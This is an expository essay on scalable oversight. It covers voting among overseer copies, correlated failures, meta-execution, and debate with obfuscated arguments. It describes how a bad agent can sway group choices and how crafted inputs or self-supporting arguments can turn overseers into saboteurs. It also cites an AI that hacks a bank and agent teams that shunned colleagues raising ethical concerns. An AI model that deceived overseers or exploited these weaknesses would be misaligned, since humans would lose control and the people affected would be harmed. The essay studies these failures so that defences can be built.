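The group can fail more often than a single agent well before that point. In the voting scheme, this happens if a lone bad agent prevails more than about a third of the time. If agents fail 1% of the time and a lone bad agent prevails half the time, the group fails 1.5% of the time.

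A bad agent can do harm even if the group never adopts its proposal. Christiano points out that it can sway the choice between the good agents' two proposals towards the one more likely to go wrong. Good agents of equal ability can counteract this by favouring the better proposal, unless the danger is too subtle for them to see.

Participants may be unequal even if they are all copies of one trained model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in a 2018 critique, to which Christiano replied point by point. A system that imitates a person perfectly needs all of that person's abilities in addition to its own, just as a person needs pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator. A model that passes for a careful human overseer may therefore be much more capable than that overseer. If one copy stops imitating, the others may still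 notice only what a human would.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is too much to expect. He hoped to train imitations that make plenty of mistakes but don't work towards harmful goals, and to have a more capable system check them. In iterated amplification, that system is the whole team. The voting scheme has no more capable checker because its members are peers.

Another remedy is to stop the participants from talking. Consensus sampling limits a bad model's influence, much like the limits on a faulty gate. Kalai and colleagues prove that the result is the same as if the safe models had produced R answers and the unsafe ones could only choose one of them or force an abstention. If R is 15, the unsafe models choose among 16 outcomes, which gives them four bits of influence however intelligent they are. They can still choose the worst of the 15 answers, much like the agent that decides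 the outcome in Christiano's discussion. Their influence also adds up over repeated calls, so using the method once at each node of a 156-node tree would allow up to 624 bits.

### Arguing takes time

Tripling a circuit adds gates but doesn't change what each gate does. Members of a deliberating group, however, have to read and criticise each other's proposals and defend their own, which leaves them less time to think about the question. Christiano said it was unclear whether anything could make up for this.

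The loss matters because ε depends on how much time an overseer has. Suppose an overseer errs 1% of the time with a full day for the question, but 2% of the time if discussion takes up part of the day. A perfect vote among three would still cut the error rate to about 0.12%. But in a real discussion, the group would beat one overseer with the full day only if a lone bad participant got its way less than about 15% of the time. In a tree with five subquestions per node and a machine vote, the same rise in ε would put the overseers above the 1.67% threshold.

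Giving everyone more time is difficult when the overseers are people. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the people in the tree work for only a day because developers need many examples of their work to train on, and there would be too few if each took a month. A designer can instead have other people vote, which takes none of the original overseers' time. Capability amplification can also make up for some of the lost thinking time, though with its usual loss of reliability.

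Models can work for longer by using more computation, though there are limits to this. In a discussion of competition with less careful projects, Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach. Tripling every subtree of the 156-node tree multiplies the work by 23. Distillation at least confines the extra computation to training.

### Sound parts and a bad result

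Error correction can't fix a design that would fail even without noise. A deliberation tree can have such a design even if all its overseers are honest and careful.

Christiano identifies two ways this could happen. One is selection, in which some ideas and habits spread through a large group more easily than others, and the ones that spread best may come to pursue goals of their own. The other is a series of innocent steps that adds up to something nobody intended. For example, an overseer asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions are sensible, but together they make the group pursue a written description of the user's values, which may be wrong, instead of helping the user and accepting correction.

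Christiano thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with selection, since they can be applied to groups as well as individuals, but he said the tools to analyse this were missing. To solve the other problem, the people in the tree must know which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid them. Being sensible isn't enough for this, and he expected success only if researchers made theoretical progress on what makes a system resist correction.

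Yudkowsky doubted that good behaviour in the parts would carry over to the whole at all. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules to answer messages in Chinese. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. In the same way, good people who carry out a program's steps can't make it act on their values if they don't understand what it is doing.

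His test case resembled the textbook on general relativity. He asked how people who each have one day, and can learn only as far as algebra in it, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. If they did it by blindly following rules, none of them could tell whether the result was being used for good or evil.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned through specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of these pressures, combine them in ways that add capability but not these pressures, and repeat. He agreed that if the agents ended up running a harmful optimisation process, the plan would be "back to square one". He thought the dispute was about whether thinking can be broken into parts, and hoped to settle it with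 experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who can check single steps of reasoning for properties that add up to a safe and intelligent whole already knows how to build a safe AI directly. Christiano largely accepted this, writing that any safe form of amplification could probably be used to build a safe AI directly, though one that needs a great deal of computation. He called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard, and guessed that it accounted for about half of their disagreement. The rest was about whether training methods like today's could ever rule out catastrophic failures.

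*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bears on the dispute. It compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks that set a business goal against ethical behaviour. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations based on US enforcement actions against companies, and two asked for software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goal better but behaved less ethically. On the advice tasks, their average ethics score was 0.48 lower than the single agents' on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams' proposals lower, at 0.38 against 0.72.

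The researchers traced much of the gap to how the teams divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored ethical constraints that weren't in their instructions. In one software task, agents had to build a news recommendation system, and false stories attracted more views. Single agents usually added hard-coded safeguards against misinformation, while teams almost never did.

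Reviewers didn't reliably catch the problem. In one run, an agent designed a balanced ranking method but then approved a colleague's code that maximised misinformation. In the advice teams, when agents raised ethical concerns, the others stopped emailing them.

More voting would not have fixed this, because the agents were mostly doing the jobs they had been given. But the gap varied by model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the advice tasks and almost disappeared on a medical software task, though it stayed the same on the news task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. The teams also differed from a deliberation tree because the advisers had fixed roles and emailed each other freely, and the instructions pushed them towards profit.

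Shen and colleagues conclude that whoever designs such a team must ensure that constraints on the whole task still apply when the task is split up. The simplest way is to repeat them in every subtask, but this takes up some of each overseer's limited time and covers only the constraints that somebody thought to write down.

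## What if the same question makes every copy of the overseer fail?

The thresholds for a deliberation tree assume that overseers err independently and equally often on every question. Copies of one person, or of one trained model, are unlikely to do so because they have the same knowledge and blind spots. A question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, and if it makes every copy fail, a vote among them can't correct the error.

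### Why the average error rate isn't enough

Suppose three overseers each err on 1% of questions. How much a vote among them helps depends on how often they err on the same questions.

| How each overseer errs | Average error | Error after a vote of three | Error after a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every question | 1% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 20% of the time on 5% of questions | 1% | 0.52% | 0% |
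| Always, on 1% of questions | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 80% of the time on 1.25% of questions | 1% | 1.12% | 1.25% |

In the last row, voting makes things worse. On the hard questions, a single overseer is wrong 80% of the time, but at least two of three overseers are wrong 89.6% of the time. A developer who measured only the average error rate couldn't tell these four cases apart.

The theory behind the table comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens if some inputs are harder than others. Their central quantity is θ(x), which in a tree is the probability that a randomly chosen overseer errs on question x. On any one question, a majority vote of three overseers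 is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, as in von Neumann's analysis. The overall error is the average of that expression over all questions, which the average of θ alone doesn't determine.

The chance that two overseers both err on a random question is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The first term is the chance that two overseers both fail if their failures are independent. If overseers always fail on the same 1% of questions and never on the rest, the first term is 0.01% and the variance adds 0.99%, for a total of 1%. Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means every question is equally hard. Overseers that never communicate can therefore still tend to fail together.

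Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting helps on average if no question misleads more than half of the overseers. An average error rate below one half doesn't guarantee that voting helps. Adding voters makes errors less likely on questions that mislead a minority of overseers, but more likely on questions that mislead a majority. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises if more are added, though it stays below that of a single program.

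Even when voting works, the independence formula can badly overstate the benefit. In a case they considered realistic, the average program fails on about one input in 5,000, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. Voting among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, while the formula predicts a cut of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the five the formula predicts.

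### Why shared failures have no threshold

Now suppose that a fraction q of questions breaks every copy of the overseer. Let c be the probability that a subtree gives a wrong answer because it contains such a question, and c′ the same probability for a tree one level taller. The question at the top breaks the overseer with probability q, and each of the b subquestions comes back wrong with probability c. So

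c′ ≤ q + bc.

Sending each subquestion to three subtrees doesn't improve this. If the copies split questions the same way, all three subtrees contain the same questions, and all three fail or none does. The vote therefore leaves c unchanged, whereas for independent errors it turned η into 3η², and the square stopped the growth. With two or more subquestions per node, the bound grows at every level for any q above zero. Over a whole tree it adds up to q(1 + b + … + b^d), or q times the number of nodes.

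Shared failures can therefore dominate even if they are a tiny part of all errors. In a tree with five subquestions per node and a machine vote among three subtrees, independent errors at a rate of 1% produce an output error rate that levels off at about 1.2%. If one question in 10,000 also makes every copy fail, shared failures alone spoil about 1.5% of trees with 156 nodes and 32% of trees with 3,906.

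Making such questions rarer only postpones the problem. The table shows the case where one question in a million makes every copy fail and each node has five subquestions.

| Levels below the root | Different questions | Chance of at least one shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 0.016% |
| 5 | 3,906 | 0.39% |
| 7 | 97,656 | 9.3% |
| 8 | 488,281 | 39% |
| 9 | 2,441,406 | 91% |

If each question has a one-in-a-million chance of making every copy of the overseer fail, a tree with a million different questions will contain at least one such question with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

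These figures treat the questions as random draws. Questions in an actual tree are about related subjects, so the dangerous ones will probably cluster. One tree might contain dozens while many others contain none. Clustering lowers the share of trees that fail, but a developer can't assume that a particular tree is free of dangerous questions.

A developer also can't easily measure q. If a test of n random questions finds no shared failure, we can be 95% confident only that q is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million test questions, each with a known right answer. Safety-critical software has a similar problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates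 such software needs.

Adding copies therefore can't control shared failures, much as Google's engineers couldn't remove correlated bursts of errors from their quantum processor by adding qubits. Either the overseers have to differ enough that they don't all fail on the same questions, or the tree has to keep those questions from reaching them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separate workers fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits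 inside a circle of a given size, and combined the results.

The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs, most of them intermediate results, was wrong.

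The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, about 127 such tests would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

We can also calculate from the published counts how much voting would have helped. The average program failed about 700 of the million tests. In a group of three programs, at least two failed on the same test about 37 times, averaged over all 2,925 possible groups. Voting would have cut the failure rate about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate more than 600-fold, to about one failure per million tests.

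A majority vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time, since no more than eight failed the same test. This meets Eckhardt and Lee's condition that no question may mislead more than half of the voters. But the 27 programs were all different. A vote among 27 copies of any one of them would have corrected nothing, and copies of one overseer may be closer to that case.

Some of the programs failed together because different students made similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between two of them, seen from the third, is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

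Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same tests, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail in only eight tests.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Testing may also catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so that a larger proportion of the remaining faults are shared. If so, careful checking in a deliberation tree could lower the average error rate while making the remaining errors more correlated.

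Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment had clear limits, since it covered a single small problem and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree programmes. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

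Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as programmers. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked each for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those programs then made no errors on a million inputs. The other 21 tended to fail together. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

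Many of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. In 121 pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from different coding tools. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

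### Mixing the wordings, the people and the plans

Von Neumann shuffled the lines in a bundle so that each vote would combine signals with different histories. The designer of a deliberation tree could similarly give the overseers different wordings of a question. Suppose that 10% of questions are risky, and that one in ten wordings of a risky question misleads every overseer who reads it. If all three overseers read the same wording, their vote is wrong 1% of the time. If each reads a wording chosen separately, that falls to 0.28%.

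Giving each voter a separate wording works because errors caused by the wording then occur independently. It backfires if most wordings of a question are misleading. If six in ten are, a vote over separate wordings is wrong 65% of the time on that question, compared with 60% for a single overseer. Rewording may also not help when the error comes from the subject itself. A planner who forgets that a new tram line takes passengers from existing buses will forget it however the ridership question is phrased.

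Whoever rewords a question has to read it first, which is a problem if reading it causes the damage. A commenter on *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* argues that if a question is unsafe to ask a real person, most ways of asking it within the tree are probably unsafe too. One possible exception is when a computer program processes the answer and no person sees it.

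Using different people, or models trained differently, should break up more of the shared failures. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, summarise an earlier result on software teams that deliberately use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances that methods A and B fail on a given input, both fail on a random input with probability

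(average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + (covariance of θ_A and θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two teams can then fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. For example, if one overseer always fails on a certain 1% of questions and another always fails on a different 1%, they never fail together, whereas independent overseers with the same failure rate would both fail on 0.01% of questions. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but a small positive one is still better than a large one.

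It is hard to find differences that reduce shared failures. In the 1986 experiment, every shared fault identified in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. In the 2026 experiment, changing the programming language or the coding tool often left the failures identical. A transport engineer and a bus driver would probably share fewer blind spots than two engineers from different universities, although the bus driver might be less accurate on many of the questions.

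Splitting the question in different ways could help more than either. If three subtrees receive the same question but split it differently, their overseers face different questions lower down, and most of those can't cause a failure in all three. Let s be the probability that a subtree fails when the question at its top is safe. A reply is wrong if the question given to all three subtrees breaks every copy, or if at least two subtrees fail separately. This gives

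s′ ≤ b(q + 3s²).

The recursion again has a squared term and a threshold. It has a stable point if q is at most 1/(12b²), which is one in 300 for five subquestions per node. With q at one in a million, the output error would settle at about six in a million however tall the tree is, including the chance that the root question itself makes the overseer fail.

This ideal case assumes that a machine counts the votes, that overseers make no other errors, and that different questions cause failures independently. It also requires plans that differ at every level of the tree. Copies of one overseer will tend to split a question in the same way, and almost every plan for forecasting ridership will include the question of how many people ride now. A question that all the plans depend on is still a single point of failure. The designer also can't save work by reusing answers.

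### When the question is an attack

Christiano was more worried about attacks, his term for inputs that make overseers stop cooperating, than about the honest mistakes discussed so far. He imagines that on one day in a million, a copy of himself feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of copies can cope with that, because two of them are unlikely to feel the urge at once. But if a clever argument persuades him to sabotage the group's work, it will persuade every copy that sees it.

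Reliability amplification deals with the urge but not with the argument, for which Christiano proposed security amplification. This combines copies of an agent into a group whose failure-causing inputs are harder to find. He measures security by how hard such inputs are to find because the share of dangerous inputs can be misleading. A person or an optimisation process searching for a dangerous input may quickly find one that would turn up only once in a trillion random questions. Training a system to win a human's approval is one such process.

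Security amplification is useful only if each round multiplies the difficulty of finding an attack. Suppose finding one initially takes 10⁸ attempts. If each round makes attacks a thousand times harder to find, four rounds raise the number to 10²⁰. If each round only adds another 10⁸ attempts, four rounds raise it to 5 × 10⁸, which would hardly hinder a determined attacker. Like reliability amplification, the method also needs a good enough starting point. Christiano thinks it is probably hopeless if random inputs often cause failures.

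### Never showing anyone the whole input

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, breaks up the input as well as the work. It stores everything as messages, each containing a little text and some pointers to other messages or to copies of the overseer. A copy of the overseer first sees only the top message, which might be "What should an agent in state [1] do after receiving input [2]?" It can then open a pointer, send a question to another copy, or reply. Each copy handles a small piece and doesn't need to see the whole input.

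Christiano illustrates the idea with an overseer who fails on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, the overseer would receive something like "the sentence with the list of words [1]". Other copies would each look at one word and answer questions about it. The copies could then build a description of the sentence's meaning, for instance that somebody isn't doing a certain activity, without any of them reading the phrase. Nobody has to know in advance that the phrase is dangerous, which matters because the attacker may know more about the overseers' weaknesses than the overseers do.

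The overseers write messages to each other too, so an attacker might get them to produce the phrase themselves. To make this harder, Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random. The attacker would then have to create a situation where the phrase is likely to appear despite the randomness. If it appears only occasionally and by chance, not every copy fails, and reliability amplification can deal with the failures.

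He makes a similar suggestion for questions that an overseer can answer only by intuition. Others can change the details of the question and compare the answers, or look for reasons to distrust intuition in that case. They can then treat the overseer's reaction as one piece of evidence rather than as conclusive.

### How simple the questions have to become

For the plan to work, some questions must be so simple that none of them is an attack. Let k₀ be the level of complexity below which questions need no further splitting, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one overseer. Christiano's condition is

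k_A > k₀.

If it holds and overseers can always split a question of complexity above k₀ into strictly simpler ones, the group can reduce any input of complexity k_A or more to pieces below k_A, all of which are safe. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one member. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and so on.

This is a threshold condition, but it applies to the complexity of questions instead of ε, the error rate that must be low enough for redundancy to work. Splitting questions works if the simplest necessary questions are simpler than the simplest dangerous ones.

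To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to choose a question at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that the person chooses question Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in about a thousand draws has a complexity of 10 bits. The person may use many strategies, but half the time they pick a random question and then pick one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. A subquestion is therefore likely to be picked if many larger questions lead to it. For example, "When did it happen?" could arise from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

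If a subquestion Q′ can arise from questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each of which has m subquestions, then

μ(Q′) > (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2m.

With 16 subquestions per question, 2m is 32. If a thousand equally likely questions lead to Q′, then Q′ is at least 31 times as likely as any one of them, and so about five bits simpler. If fewer than 32 lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee any simplification. Each subquestion therefore has to leave out at least five bits of information about the question it came from. Christiano didn't think this definition of complexity could be exactly right and expected someone to find a better one.

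Christiano proposed using brute force to test how complex the simplest attack on a person is. A person writing a random question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce about two million. He guessed that deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, which would make it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer.

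He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. In bits, this puts k_A between about 27 and 100. That range is very wide, and at the lower end a tree would have little room to ask everything it needs to.

A question can cause an honest mistake with much less complexity than an attack needs. Whether three points fit inside a circle is a simple question, yet coding agents from several companies wrote programs that got it wrong in the same way. Even if k_A is high for attacks, the simplest question that misleads every copy may be well below k₀, and splitting questions further won't remove it. So meta-execution is at best a defence against rare, elaborate inputs, and the tree still needs varied overseers or outside checks to catch ordinary misconceptions.

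### What the small pieces leave out

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution alone clearly can't work, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

A group of overseers may be vulnerable even if no single overseer is. An entrant in Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach pointed out that meta-execution can carry out any computation, since messages can store data and overseers can follow instructions in them. An attacker might therefore write an input that gets the group to run the attacker's program, while each overseer sees only a harmless step. Restricting what each overseer sees could make this kind of attack harder to notice.

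Splitting removes information from subquestions, which makes them simpler and safer but also loses skills. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gave the example of translation. A person who translates well from French relies on years of experience. They can't write down most of what they know, and can use it only by reading whole sentences. If no overseer may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may know no French at all and have to consult a dictionary.

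Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to continue with what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. He argued that the important question is whether enough copies of this overseer could still learn anything they need from outside sources, including books and human experts. If they could, they might relearn French and store what they learned in a form they could use safely. He didn't know whether such a small set of questions would be enough for general reasoning.

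Dai thought the losses would extend beyond translation. Understanding a request and working out what its author would object to may also depend on knowledge that people can't put into words. An overseer without that knowledge would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice when a sentence had two meanings. Asking outside experts raises the same dilemma, because long conversations could expose them to attacks, while short ones might leave out knowledge the group needs.

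Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would consider this wrong. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence and expected a capable system to avoid it. He worried more about systems that hide what they do so that nobody can correct them. But an overseer who has lost the relevant background knowledge could repeatedly make the kind of mistake in Dai's example, and every copy would make it on the same requests.

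Bad arguments that support themselves are a further problem. Suppose an argument convinces an overseer when it shouldn't. The group can check it more abstractly by asking whether each conclusion follows from its premises, without anyone reading the whole argument. If one step is deceptive, the group can split it further. But somebody still has to judge whether the sequence of steps should persuade, and that judgment may also be wrong.

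An attacker might find an argument that passes at every level. The overseer would be convinced by the argument, then by the description of that evaluation, then by the description of the second evaluation, and so on. Christiano had trouble imagining a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as an attack. But if a wrong argument of this kind exists, attacking the group is no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds are added.

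## Can a tree be arranged so that a few wrong answers do not matter?

Repeating the work doesn't correct a mistake that every copy of the overseer makes. A designer can instead accept a conclusion only if it would still hold with some of the subanswers reversed. Then a few shared misconceptions won't spoil the result, as long as the argument doesn't depend on exactly those points.

### Ninety-nine papers

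*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose an overseer reviews each of 99 papers. If 66 papers support the claim, at least 17 reviews have to be wrong to change the majority, but if only 50 do, one wrong review is enough.

The sensitivity of a decomposition is how easily a few wrong subanswers can change the answer computed from them. Li and colleagues measure it with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To find ρ, we give each subanswer a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subanswers whose reversal would change the answer has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ.

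With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them can change the result, so each needs a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, any one of them can change the result, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all b subanswers to be true, ρ is b.

The table shows how often the majority comes out wrong if each review is wrong 10% of the time.

| Papers that support the claim | Wrong reviews needed to reverse it | Sensitivity ρ | Chance of reversal, independent errors | Highest possible chance, dependent errors |
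|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 45% | 100% |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 | 7% | 92% |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 0.0018% | 39% |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 3 × 10⁻²² % | 20% |

If the reviewers err independently, a two-thirds majority is wrong about 18 times in a million, while a one-vote majority is right only slightly more than half the time.

The last column drops the assumption of independence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) calls an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most η, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρη, however the errors depend on each other. The paper shows that this is equivalent to having fractional block sensitivity at most ρ. An error rate of 10% can become 39% if, 39% of the time, some misconception makes 17 of the 66 favourable reviews wrong, chosen at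 random, and otherwise nobody makes a mistake. Each favourable review is then wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 39% of the time.

In a deliberation tree, ρ takes the place of the branching factor in the formula for compounding errors:

η′ ≤ ε + ρη.

An overseer can therefore ask 99 subquestions without multiplying the error by 99. But ρ is at least 1 whenever the subanswers can affect the conclusion, and it is almost 2 even when all 99 papers agree. Low sensitivity slows the growth of errors, but stopping that growth also requires some independence.

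### Errors in the worst places

Errors do the most damage if an opponent chooses where they fall. If every supported claim in a tree has the support of 66 of its 99 subclaims, an opponent who wants to reverse the root has to reverse 17 of its subanswers, 17 of the subanswers below each of those, and so on. This takes wrong answers at 17% of the leaves in a tree with one level, 2.9% with two and 0.5% with three. Wrong answers at 1% of the leaves can therefore reverse the root of the three-level tree but not the two-level tree.

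Circuit theorists have studied opponents of this kind. In the 1990s, Kleitman, Leighton and Ma asked how to build a reliable circuit when a few "and" gates have been mixed in with the "or" gates, and vice versa, and nobody can tell them apart. More generally, they considered short-circuited gates, which pass on one of their inputs instead of computing a result. The opponent chooses which gates are faulty and which input each one passes on. According to *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* (2018), the error floor in von Neumann's model led the three to study these faults.

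Some earlier circuits could withstand a fixed number of faults. In 2012, Kalai, Lewko and Rao showed how to rebuild any formula so that it still works if just under 1/6 of the gates on every path from input to output are faulty. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues, 2018) raised this limit to 1/5 and proved that some formulas can't reach 1/5 without becoming exponentially larger.

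The method translates the formula into a conversation between two parties, protects the conversation against corrupted messages, and translates it back into a formula. Each message points to the sender's last message that arrived intact, so the intact messages form a chain. An opponent can add false messages to the end of this chain, but by then it contains enough correct ones to finish the computation.

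In a deliberation tree, a short-circuited gate would be an overseer who receives conflicting subanswers and believes the wrong one. A suitably built tree would still give the right answer if almost a fifth of the overseers on every line of argument failed in this way, even if they all failed for the same reason. But the analogy does not cover overseers who misread subanswers that agree, because a short-circuited gate is never wrong when its inputs agree. The theorem also assumes that the formula's inputs are correct, and in a tree those inputs are human judgments at the leaves, which may be wrong.

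### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

A large tree has too many leaves for people to judge them all. In the debates that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed, people judge only one leaf. One AI system, usually called Alice, defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. Another, called Bob, disputes one of them. Alice splits that subclaim further, and the debate continues until the disagreement is simple enough for a human to settle.

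Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a piece of software. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that a different version is installed. The human only has to check the version number.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle problems far too large for the judge to work through, but their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become too long to write out when broken into steps that a human can judge. Real debaters may therefore be unable to present the whole argument, so they have to choose which part of it to examine.

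In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the flaw, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these subclaims is false, but an honest opponent could reliably tell which at every step only if they could also find the factors.

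Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater constructs such an argument by adding subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false subclaim, but even the debater who built it doesn't know which one.

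Every step the judge might check in a long honest argument is correct, and so are almost all the steps in an obfuscated one. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

They concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking it at random would expose a false conclusion. This requires the argument to be either small or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

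### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Even a perfect debate gives only the answer the full tree would have given, including the effects of any human errors at the leaves. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to allow for these errors. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. The human may get the same question wrong every time, so the assumption allows for shared failures.

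Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the human's answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions, choosing both the questions and the new answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if some argument for the claim survives every replacement Bob could make. This protects against the human's real errors because Bob could replace exactly the wrong answers with the right ones.

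Bob can't write out such a long list of questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, for each question separately, whether to reject the human's answer. The developers can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. The copy would have to plan its objections to the whole tree in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

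A more basic difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring the human's error rate. The human may be right about nearly all ordinary questions, but debaters trained to win may ask very different ones. If the human errs on 1% of ordinary questions and the debaters make some questions 50 times as common as usual, the human could be wrong about half of the questions that come up. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the ordinary distribution. Whichever questions are counted, the limit on the human's errors remains an assumption.

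Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment. The first was that nobody can measure ε by experiment if the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with the human's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers, if developers know which distribution to sample from. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

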